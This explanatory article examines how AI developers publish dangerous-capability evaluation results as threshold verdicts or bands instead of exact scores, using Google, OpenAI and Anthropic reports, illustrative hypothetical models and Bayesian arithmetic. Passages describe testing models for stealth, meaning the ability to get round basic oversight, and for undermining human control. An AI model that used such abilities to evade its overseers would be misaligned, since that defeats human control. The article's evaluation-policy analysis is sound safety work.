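# Reporting dangerous AI capability results as threshold verdicts or bands instead of scores

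## How a test result becomes a published verdict or band

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone do great harm. The tests mainly cover three fields: biology and chemistry (where the concern is advice on making weapons), cyber attacks, and autonomous work (long technical jobs that a model carries out with nobody directing it). Government institutes and independent evaluators run similar tests. The public often learns much less than the testers know. A company may announce that its new model is below a threshold, or that it belongs in the level "High", without saying how many questions the model got right.

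Suppose a company gives its new model, Larch, 200 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, and Larch answers 116 correctly. The company can publish the exact score, 58%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 65%. It can publish a band and say that Larch scored "between 40% and 60%". It can publish a verdict that Larch is below the company's threshold for biological risk. Or it can write that Larch went through extensive biological testing and that the company found no reason to delay release. All four statements can be true of Larch, but the last could also be true of a model that scored 20%.

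A score is the numerical result of one capability test. A band is a published range, or one level in an ordered series, that covers many possible scores. A verdict is a published statement that a model is above or below a threshold, or that its developer cannot rule out that it is above. Coarsening means replacing a precise result with a verdict or a band before publication. Detail disappears when testers compare a score with a cut-off, and again when the developer merges many results and opinions into one judgment.

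### The tests behind the number

Larch's test was a benchmark, the simplest kind of test, which is a fixed set of questions. A computer can often grade the answers, so developers can run a benchmark on every model. One common choice is LAB-Bench, a collection of practical biology research tasks, according to the technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers.

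In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal and must act over many steps. Cyber testers often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The score is usually the share of tasks solved.

A human uplift study instead measures how much better people do a task with the model than without it, a difference called uplift. Researchers typically assign participants at random to two groups, give one the model and the other only ordinary tools such as internet search, and set both the same work. Such a study comes closest to measuring the harm itself, but it is slow and expensive, and the Frontier Model Forum doubts that developers can run one for every model. Its results can also be wrong, because the organisers give participants a laboratory and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find for himself,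 and because a small study can miss a real effect in the noise.

A score means little without a baseline, which is the result of a comparison group, usually human experts or novices, on the same test. A score of 58% looks modest if biology undergraduates average 60% on Larch's questions and working virologists 75%, but alarming if the virologists average 40%. The comparison also depends on whether the humans could search the internet, how long they had, and whether anyone paid them to try hard.

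The score can change just as much with elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Suppose Larch refused 30 of the 200 questions because its training had taught it to avoid dangerous biology. Its 116 correct answers would be 58% of all the questions but 68% of the 170 it attempted, and someone who got round the refusals would have the stronger model. Developers therefore try to test versions that hardly ever refuse. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, testers also use the highest capability settings and the best available scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and memory. OpenAI still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because outsiders keep finding better methods after release.

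### From a score to a cut-off

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives an example that fits Larch well. In it, novices with undergraduate science training score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. Before running the test on a model, the testers register that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability. They reason that picking the right answer from a list is much easier than helping someone at the bench, so a model that can't do it very probably can't help at the bench either. A score of 60% or more would be weak evidence of that ability and would call for further testing.

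The testers treat a score below 60% as a rule-out result, meaning strong evidence that the capability is absent. This test cannot produce a rule-in result, which would be strong evidence that the capability is present, so even a perfect score would only lead the testers to gather more evidence. Tests can often support only one of these two conclusions. An easy test can rule out a capability in a weak model but can't rule it in for a strong one, while a very hard test can only rule a capability in.

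Larch scored 58%, two points below the cut-off, which is well within the uncertainty of its score. A model that scored 20% would get the same reassuring verdict. Once the testers record "below the cut-off" and discard the scores, nobody can tell the two results apart.

Companies set such cut-offs ahead of time under various names. OpenAI has "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are levels of performance that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous capability. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "alert thresholds". An alert threshold is generally a test result set below the level of real concern to warn that a model is getting close, but Google's may also draw on expert assessments. Google may also update the threshold if a model reaches it but the company's analysts conclude that the model is still far from the dangerous level and that the risks remain acceptable.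 A report that a model "has not reached the alert threshold" can therefore correspond to different scores in different years.

### From many results to one judgment

A cut-off on a test is only a stand-in for a capability threshold, the level of real-world ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Companies usually define these thresholds in words. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give people with basic technical training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. That definition contains no number, and it describes uplift, while the cheap tests that every model goes through mostly measure something else. Somebody has to decide whether 58% on troubleshooting questions, together with a dozen other results, amounts to meaningful help for a novice.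 The Frontier Model Forum counts this judgment among the most challenging parts of the work.

OpenAI staff put each new frontier model through automated tests and compile the scores, with notes on anything odd, in an internal Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from several departments. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which may mean attempts by human experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators. It bases its finding on the scores and on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. Even when every automated result falls below its cut-off, the group "may" conclude under the policy that the model lacks the capability, but it does not have to. The company's leadership then approves or rejects the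 group's recommendation. Google acknowledges that its own assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

This is why a published verdict usually depends on more than a single score. Two more hypothetical models, Alder and Rowan, show how. Alder gets 58% on the troubleshooting questions, the same as Larch, but experts who spend a week with it find that it can talk a beginner through failures the question set never covered, so the company places it above the threshold. Rowan gets 74%, 16 points more than Larch, but a well-run uplift study finds that novices who use it do no better than novices with a search engine, so the company places it below the threshold, as it did Larch. Nobody could work out the score from the verdict, or predict the verdict from the score alone.

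Developers sometimes place a model below a threshold without a new test of the dangerous ability, so the verdict may mean little more than that the model is no stronger than an earlier one. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, a developer can judge a model safe because it does consistently worse on general and scientific benchmarks than an older model the developer has already judged safe. For a later version of a model, Google first checks whether performance has risen materially, and repeats the full assessment only if the rise could undermine its earlier case that the risks were acceptable.

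A few companies rely heavily on numerical benchmarks instead. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, singles out xAI and Magic for this. An outsider who had the benchmark could in principle rerun the test and check the verdict, which isn't possible when the verdict rests on a committee's judgment. Microsoft, in a passage that METR quotes, defends thresholds described in words because they leave flexibility while the understanding of risk is still developing. This argument has some merit, because capture-the-flag exercises reproduce only part of a real attack, and a strict numerical rule based on them would not fully measure a model's ability to carry one out.

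Developers also choose whether to publish the scores next to the verdict. OpenAI promises to publish information on its capability tests and its reasoning for major releases, but it reserves the right to redact or summarise it to protect safety or intellectual property.

### The forms a coarse report takes

The plainest form is the two-way verdict: above the threshold or below it.

Other developers use ordered levels. Microsoft has four: low, medium, high and critical. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a "medium" model gives some help to someone with doctoral-level training who wants to develop a known threat. A "high" model gives meaningful uplift to such an expert working on a novel threat, or to someone with an ordinary science education working on a known one. OpenAI once had levels with the same four names, but dropped "low" and "medium" in April 2025 because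 they played no operational part in its work. METR notes that OpenAI had rated its o1-preview model "medium" for its ability to help experts plan the production of known biological threats. Under the 2025 framework, a model like that is classed only as not High, which no longer distinguishes it from weaker models.

A company can also report against a warning level below the main threshold. In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels" below its existing "critical capability levels", for risks that are significant but not severe. Unlike alert thresholds, these are themselves capability thresholds and come with safeguards. When a company reports that a model has reached an alert threshold, readers similarly learn that the model is somewhere near the main threshold.

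"Cannot rule out" describes the evidence more than the model. It means that the tests did not rule out the capability, but the developer has not concluded that the capability is present. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI used this wording in August 2026, with the caution that the assessment was preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated plainly that the model met the Critical threshold.

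The last form is a one-sided bound, such as "Larch can complete tasks that take a skilled person at least ten hours". Testers tend to report one when a test runs out of hard items. If the longest task in the collection takes ten hours and the model finishes nearly all the tasks, the testers can state a minimum for its ability but not a maximum. They can also report an upper bound, such as "no more than 10% of tasks", but it is only as good as the elicitation behind it.

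The bare assurance that testing raised no concerns belongs to none of these forms. It names neither a threshold nor a range.

### Why a verdict also reports a decision

The thresholds come from safety policies that companies began to publish in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, credits the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy that September. It paired capability levels with the protections each would require, and the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI followed in December 2023. Google DeepMind (2024) added "early warning evaluations", which the company would run often enough to get advance warning that a model was approaching a critical level.

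At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this kind. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies, nine of them with capability thresholds. Lawmakers have since built on the same design. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

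A model's published level affects whether a company can release it and what safeguards it needs. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company's two thresholds "map to specific operational commitments". A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them while it is still in development. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025 and since replaced, the company could release a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the stronger safeguards were in place. Google considers the risk of releasing a model acceptable if the model has reached none of Google's levels. So when a company reports that Larch is below the threshold, it is also announcing that it may release Larch without the additional safeguards.

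A verdict depends on more than the test result, above all on how bad it would be to get the verdict wrong. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers may send too many models for closer testing, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. By the same reasoning, a company that already has its safeguards running can declare as a precaution that a model has reached a capability level, without establishing whether it has. A verdict of "above" then tells the reader a lot about the company's safeguards but little about the model's ability.

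Companies also change their decision rules. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has sections on risk reports, their redaction and their review by outsiders. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. A level can keep its name through such revisions while its meaning changes. In OpenAI's first framework, "high" was a level of risk before safeguards, but since April 2025 it has been a level of capability.

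## What AI developers have published, model by model

Google published safety results for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. It found the newer model better at cyber attack and machine-learning research, yet reached the same verdict on both models in every field it tested. It gave exact scores for some tests and only a one-sentence description for others. A reader comparing the two reports can therefore learn more from the scores that appear in both than from the verdicts.

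### Google's levels

The main threshold in Google's framework is the critical capability level. To set one, Google works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, then looks for the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. A model reaches the cyber security level if its help with high-impact attacks is enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons uses the same phrase and applies to help for people with low to medium resources. Google also has an exploratory level for manipulation and two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches one of the research levels if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

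To connect test results with real harm, Google reviewed more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the past 15 years with specialists. The specialists estimated what each phase had cost the attackers and how much of the work AI might take over. Google treats a model's test results as evidence of how much money and effort the model would save an attacker.

Google sets its alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than its critical capability levels (CCLs) to leave time before a model reaches them. As long as a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that nothing it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the CCL. Once a model passes the alert threshold, Google can no longer assume this and has to look more closely. If tests don't settle whether a model has reached the CCL, Google uses a separate wording, "cannot rule out being at the CCL".

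### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives two scores alongside its cyber verdict. For the first, testers gave the model the 12 hardest of 50 capture-the-flag challenges, each covering a single difficult step, such as writing an attack on a known weakness. They made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if at least one succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It used an unintended shortcut on two of the 11, but Google's specialists thought it could probably have solved them without one and counted both.

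That result put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold. Google then used 13 new challenges, each simulating a complete attack, to test whether the model had also reached the critical level. The model has to find a weakness, exploit it, explore the network behind it and break in again further on. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google concluded from this preliminary result that the model was still below the critical level.

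A reader can follow this reasoning and see its weakness. The zero counts only attacks the model completed from end to end, so a model that completed three of four stages would score the same as one that failed at the start. Still, a reader knows that the older challenges were nearly all solved and that the verdict depended on the newer ones, which remained unsolved.

Three months later, Google DeepMind wrote in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) that the new model "shows an increase in cyber capabilities compared to Gemini 3 Pro". The model had again reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. Google gave no cyber score. Only one of the 12 older challenges was left to solve, so a large improvement would have shown up mainly as more reliable success on those 12 or as progress on the 13 full attacks. Gemini 3 Pro had completed none of the full attacks, and this was Google's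 main published evidence that it was below the critical level, so outsiders would have wanted to know if Gemini 3.1 Pro had completed even one. Readers can't tell whether it completed none of the 13 or several.

Google also tested the model with and without Deep Think, a mode in which the model does more computation before it answers. After accounting for the extra computation, the testers found that Deep Think did considerably worse on the cyber tests. Even with a lot of computation, it showed no greater ability. This offers some reassurance that Deep Think is not the more dangerous mode, though Google again gave no figures.

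Google was more generous with numbers in some of the other fields.

| Field | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Verdict on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | 11 of 12 hard challenges, 0 of 13 full attacks | "An increase", no score | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |
| CBRN | "Occasionally actionable" information; chart of three outside question sets | "Highly accurate and actionable" information, no score | Alert threshold not reached |
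| Manipulation | Maximum odds ratio of 3.6 | Maximum odds ratio of 3.6 | Alert threshold not reached |
| Machine-learning research | Average of 1.04 on RE-Bench | Average of 1.27 on RE-Bench | Alert threshold not reached |
| Stealth and situational awareness | 1 of 4 and 3 of 11 challenges | Almost 100% success on three challenges, no total | Critical level not reached |

Machine-learning research shows the clearest trend. Google used five research engineering tasks from RE-Bench, where a score of 1 corresponds to a solution written by a human expert. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27. On one task, the newer model cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94. Google's description of the margin also changed, from "substantially below" the alert threshold in November to "remains beneath" it in February. The February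 card does not give the threshold as a number, so readers can infer only that it is above 1.27.

In the manipulation experiment, some participants talked to the model about a topic and others read flashcards with the common arguments. The odds ratio compares the odds that people changed their minds in the two groups. Google gave this figure for both models, so readers can see that it did not change, which they could not have learned from the repeated verdict alone.

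For CBRN, a reader has to compare the wording of Google's entries. Gemini 3 Pro gave "accurate and occasionally actionable information" but "generally" failed to offer instructions that were new or complete enough to help an attacker significantly. In the February entry, the information was "highly accurate and actionable", and the model "still" failed to offer such instructions "for critical stages". The change in wording suggests that the model had moved closer to the threshold, but Google based the February entry on Deep Think mode, which may account for part of the difference, and may not have chosen every adverb with a comparison in mind. Two scores on the same question set would have settled whether the model had moved closer.

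In November Google published exact counts for its tests of stealth (a model's ability to get round basic oversight) and situational awareness (its ability to work out the details of its own setting). In February Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, and that the model's results elsewhere were inconsistent. It did not give a new total out of 11, so readers can't compare the overall result with November's.

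### A verdict that improved while a score rose

Google found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. At first Google could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but after further analysis it concluded that the model had not. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did not reach even the alert threshold.

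The newer model received a more reassuring verdict, although its scores had not fallen significantly on either of two biology tests. Google found a statistically significant improvement on LAB-Bench's practical biology tasks, with a notable gain over Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on questions about cloning DNA. It found no significant change on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Anyone who saw only these two verdicts would conclude that the newer model knew less about dangerous biology.

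In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google attributed the reversal to its September 2025 revision of the framework, which it considered "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Google DeepMind (2025) described that revision as sharpening the definitions to identify the threats that most needed strict controls. The argument is reasonable. As Google points out, correct answers to multiple-choice questions are necessary for helping an attacker but far from sufficient, and its expert testers found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved people time on information they could find on the web. A developer should be able to correct a threshold that it set too low. But Google could show that the threshold had moved, and that the model had not become weaker, only because it published the benchmark comparison and the explanation alongside the verdict.

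Google ran its full set of CBRN tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro than the one it released. It ran only limited extra tests on the final version after finding no material change in capability between the two, a finding that readers have to take on trust.

Google added two tracked capability levels in April 2026. The one for CBRN closely resembles the critical level, but refers to "significant" harm instead of "severe" harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary in a newsletter on AI risk, objects that Google never explains how significant and severe harm differ in practice. A reader told that a model has reached the tracked level but not the critical one therefore knows that the critical level is higher, but not by how much.

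The April framework's other tracked level, for stealth and situational awareness, has almost exactly the same definition as Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, an exploratory critical level in Google's Gemini 3 Pro report. A model would reach that earlier level if it had enough stealth and situational awareness that, without extra safeguards, Google could not rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. A reader comparing a 2025 report with a later one could mistake the same finding for a less serious one. The change was not simply a downgrade, because Google attached explicit rules for accepting the risk to the new level and had attached none to the old one.

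Google created no tracked level for cyber attack, although one would have helped most there. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had all reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. Google calls the gap between the two marginal, although it covers a lot of progress across these four models.

### Gemini 4

Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected cyber defenders, and Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* in October 2026. In the executive summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter commentary *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google reported "a significant step up in capability" over earlier Gemini models. It wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds", where "unmitigated" means without safeguards. The thresholds were the critical levels for cyber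 attack and CBRN (biology only), and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness.

The word "approaching" makes the cyber verdict ambiguous. A model that has passed an alert threshold is approaching the critical level almost by definition, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already passed one in 2025, so read literally, the sentence contains nothing new about cyber attack. Mowshowitz took the summary to mean that Argon had "potentially" crossed key thresholds. His reading fits better with the rest of the summary, in which Google said it had added safeguards in response to the change in capability. The older phrase "cannot rule out being at the CCL" would have been clearer.

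For biology, Google placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the alert threshold in February, but in October it could not rule out that Argon was approaching the critical level.

Although the report was long, Mowshowitz complained that he often had no way to tell what its scores meant, which shows why a score needs a baseline. He also accused Google of comparing Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead. His clearest example concerned flattery of users rather than a dangerous capability such as weapons development or cyber attack. Switching comparison models would do more damage in a dangerous-capability test, because outsiders can only see how capabilities are changing if the developer keeps comparing with the same models.

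For machine-learning research, Google added a broad assessment of how far AI had automated its own work. One section heading reads "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and another says that some components "are getting automated, but humans remain involved". The assessment is probably closer to what the critical levels are about than a handful of benchmark tasks, but findings in this form can't extend the series that went from 1.04 to 1.27.

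Google's product announcements gave exact scores. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Argon scored 68% on CWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix security flaws. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing security flaws* (2026) reports that Carbon, the next model, scored 71.0% on what appears to be the same test. Carbon also scored 88.2% at finding vulnerabilities in real software and 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can determine if attackers could exploit a vulnerability. Google said testers ran these evaluations without guardrails, so the scores are close to what an attacker could achieve after getting around the safeguards.

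Help Net Security reports several exact scores for Carbon but no capability level, so its readers can't tell how far the scores are from Google's critical level. Readers of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card had the opposite problem. Carbon went first to a small group of cyber defenders, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its release to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November. Google left cyber scores out of the February card, for whatever reason, but it evidently did not consider every such score too sensitive to publish.

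### OpenAI

OpenAI has raised its published levels several times, and its wording has sometimes been more informative than the level. When it released the reasoning model o3 in April 2025, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. o3's formal level was "not High", the same as that of much weaker models, but readers could tell from the phrase "on the cusp" that it was close to the High threshold.

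Three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer by itself, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice to that extent. Readers of the April warning had reason to expect this, but the two verdicts don't show how much the models had improved in between. A small gain would have been enough to move from "on the cusp" to High, and OpenAI could also have made the change with no gain if it had become less willing to accept the remaining doubt.

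OpenAI's rating of its models' cyber security capabilities rose two levels in 2026. In February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High, again as a precaution. In August it said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and on 1 September it gave the model a firm Critical rating.

OpenAI's High and Critical levels are far apart. Under its 2025 framework, a model is High in cyber security if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A model that has only just reached High gets the same label as one that will reach Critical after one more round of training. OpenAI went from one threshold to the other in about seven months,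 but the label did not reflect that until August, so outsiders who had only the levels to go by had less than a month's notice.

### Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy required ASL-3 for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic explained that it applied the safeguards because it was "unable to rule out" that Opus 4 could give this much help, without claiming that it could.

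Anthropic published a good deal of evidence alongside that verdict. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of seven developers by a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, credits Anthropic with more than ten biological and chemical evaluations, with numerical results and both human and AI baselines. The evaluations fill about 16 pages of the system card and include an uplift trial on acquiring biological weapons, long questions about virology, and a test of whether the model could get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening. Experts also probed the model against the next level up, ASL-4. Readers could use the separate results to judge whether Anthropic had been cautious or had only just stayed within its own rules.

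Readers can also use the scores to check which tests failed to rule out the capability, and by how much, which they could not learn from the words "unable to rule out" alone.

Anthropic has since divided its weapons thresholds by the kind of weapon. CB-1 covers known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones, which could do far more damage. A verdict that a model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2 places the model in a band, as OpenAI's High does, and this band is also very wide. It runs from a model that helps a science graduate follow established methods to one that falls just short of helping an expert team make a novel weapon.

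Anthropic also sums up overall risk in words. It rated the risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in the summer of 2026 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic therefore thought the risk had grown, but no number separates the two ratings, so readers can't tell from the words alone how much it had grown. They also can't tell why, because overall risk depends on what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well the safeguards work. The rating could have changed because Opus 5.5 was more capable or because Anthropic had become less sure of its safeguards.

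Even so, the one-word change was worth publishing. If Anthropic had reported only whether the risk was acceptable, it would presumably have given the same answer for both models, since it released both.

### Developers that published little or nothing

The Future of Life Institute entered "None" under biological and chemical tests for DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that attracted worldwide attention in early 2025. An outsider cannot tell from this entry whether DeepSeek ran no such tests or ran some and did not publish the results. If nobody had tested R1, the obvious remedy would be to test it, which outsiders could do because DeepSeek had released the model for anyone to download. But if DeepSeek had withheld alarming results, the remedy would be to make it publish them.

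Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, Fortune (2025) found, while claiming that the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". Critics accused the company of breaking promises it had made to the US government and at an international summit, an accusation Google called "inaccurate". Some weeks after the launch, Google published a six-page model card and promised that a fuller technical report would follow. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, thought the information in the card "meager", according to Fortune. By July, the Future of Life Institute was crediting Google for numerical results on the model and a moderate level of detail.

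The delay in publishing safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro matters because Google DeepMind later named it, in the Gemini 3 Pro report, as a model that had originally reached the alert threshold for cyber attack. For weeks, people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro but had no way to know whether it had reached that threshold. Even a bare verdict of "alert threshold reached" would have shown them that the model no longer had a comfortable margin.

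Other developers now publish more than they used to. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* includes Meta's Safety & Preparedness Report for its Muse Spark model. In its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI promises methods and results for CBRN, cyber security and harmful manipulation. However, each company sets its own thresholds and usually chooses its own tests. Google's critical level, OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 all concern help with weapons, but each company words its threshold differently and judges its own models against it. Readers therefore can't use these levels to tell whether a Gemini model is more dangerous than a Claude model.

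## What a reader can calculate from a verdict or a band

When a company announces that a model is below a threshold, how much this should reassure a reader depends on how often the company's test is wrong. Suppose a company tests a new model, Hazel, for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and announces that Hazel is below its threshold. Before the announcement, a reader thought there was a 30% chance that Hazel had this ability. The reader also knows that the test gives the verdict "below" 10% of the time when a model has the ability and 80% of the time when it doesn't.

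Out of 1,000 models like Hazel, 300 would have the ability, and 30 of those would get "below" by mistake. Of the 700 that lack it, 560 would get "below". So 30 of the 590 models that get "below" would have the ability, and the reader's estimate for Hazel should fall from 30% to about 5%.

This is Bayes' rule, which statisticians often write with odds:

odds after the verdict = odds before it × (chance of the verdict if the model has the ability ÷ chance of the verdict if it lacks it)

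The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. For Hazel it is 10% divided by 80%, or one eighth, which takes the odds from 3:7 to 3:56.

The same announcement would be weaker evidence if the test were worse. If models with the ability got "below" half the time, the reader's estimate would fall only to 21%. If they got it 80% of the time, as often as models without the ability, the estimate would stay at 30%. Kaur (2026) makes the same point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* about people who try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. If their method works equally often on safe and unsafe models, its failure on a particular model is no evidence that the model is safe.

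A reader who doesn't know the error rates can't tell which of these three tests the company ran. If all three seem equally likely, the estimate should fall to 20%, even if the company ran the best one. If the reader doesn't know the cut-off either, they can't estimate Hazel's score from the verdict. A company with a cut-off of 90% could truthfully report "below the cut-off" for a model that scored 85%.

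For chemical and biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to publish much of what this calculation needs, including the number of questions, the uncertainty in the score and the results that would rule the capability in or out. The error rates are harder to get, because to measure how often a test fails to flag a dangerous model, a developer would need a set of models it already knew were dangerous.

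Even a perfect result can be weak evidence if harmful answers are rare. Kaur imagines a model that gives no harmful answer to any of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, and compares two possible rates of harmful answers, one half the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the perfect result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07 for the higher rate against the lower, and a reader who put the chance of the higher rate at 30% should lower it to 3%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the reader's estimate falls only to 25%.

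Kaur also uses a theorem from information theory to show that turning a score into a verdict can at best preserve the evidence the score provided, unless the developer also drew on other evidence.

### A 48-question test with a cut-off at 60%

Suppose the company gave Hazel 48 questions and set the cut-off at 60%. Hazel's true rate is the share it would get right if the company could ask an unlimited number of similar questions. With only 48, Hazel may get an easy set or a hard one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance variation, for questions marked right or wrong:

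standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. At a true rate of 55%, the formula gives 7.2 percentage points. Hazel's true rate is only 5 points below the cut-off, so its measured score will often be above it.

To score at least 60%, Hazel needs 29 correct answers. The chance of that depends on its true rate:

| True rate | Chance of the verdict "above" |
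|---|---|
| 40% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 55% | 27% |
| 60% | 54% |
| 65% | 79% |
| 70% | 94% |

With a cut-off of 60%, a model with a true rate of 55% gets the wrong verdict about a quarter of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65% wrongly gets "below" 21% of the time. Mistakes are rare when the true rate is far from the cut-off. A reader who knows only the verdict can't tell whether the model was almost certain to get it or nearly as likely to get the opposite one.

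More questions make a wrong verdict less likely. On a 200-question test, a model with a true rate of 55% would get "above" only about 9% of the time. But the formula assumes that the questions are independent. Miller shows that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times what the simple formula gave. If Hazel's 48 questions came in groups about the same experiments and the standard error doubled to 14 points, the chance of a wrong "above" would rise to more than a third.

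The usual error bars are also too narrow for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests for which they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, standard 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. If a model gets every question wrong, the standard formula gives an error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods, including the Wilson interval, which avoids this. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 full cyber attacks in Google's test, which gives a Wilson interval from 0 to 23% if those 13 were a random sample of similar attacks.

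An exact score would also improve the reader's estimate of the danger. Suppose the reader thinks that a dangerous model would have a true rate of 70% on the 48 questions and a safe one 50%, and again starts at a 30% chance of danger. The verdict "below" lowers this to 3%. If the company instead announces that Hazel got 28 answers right, one short of the cut-off, the estimate is 16%. If Hazel got 24 right, it is less than 1%. The verdict's 3% is correct on average across the models that get it, but it is too low for a model with 28 correct answers and too high for one with 24.

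### The same verdicts for fast and slow progress

A series of verdicts can hide how fast models are improving. Suppose one company releases four Ash models and another releases four Elm models. Both use the same test, which has a cut-off of 60% and is so large that chance hardly affects the scores. The Ash scores rise by 15 points with each release and the Elm scores by 2.

| Release | Ash score | Elm score | Verdict on both | Ash, with a warning level at 50% | Elm, with a warning level at 50% |
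|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | Below | Below warning level | Warning level reached |
| 2 | 35% | 57% | Below | Below warning level | Warning level reached |
| 3 | 50% | 59% | Below | Warning level reached | Warning level reached |
| 4 | 65% | 61% | Above | Above | Above |

Without the warning level, the two companies publish identical verdicts. If each keeps its pace, the next Ash model will score 80% and the next Elm model 63%, a difference that matters to anyone deciding how quickly to strengthen safeguards.

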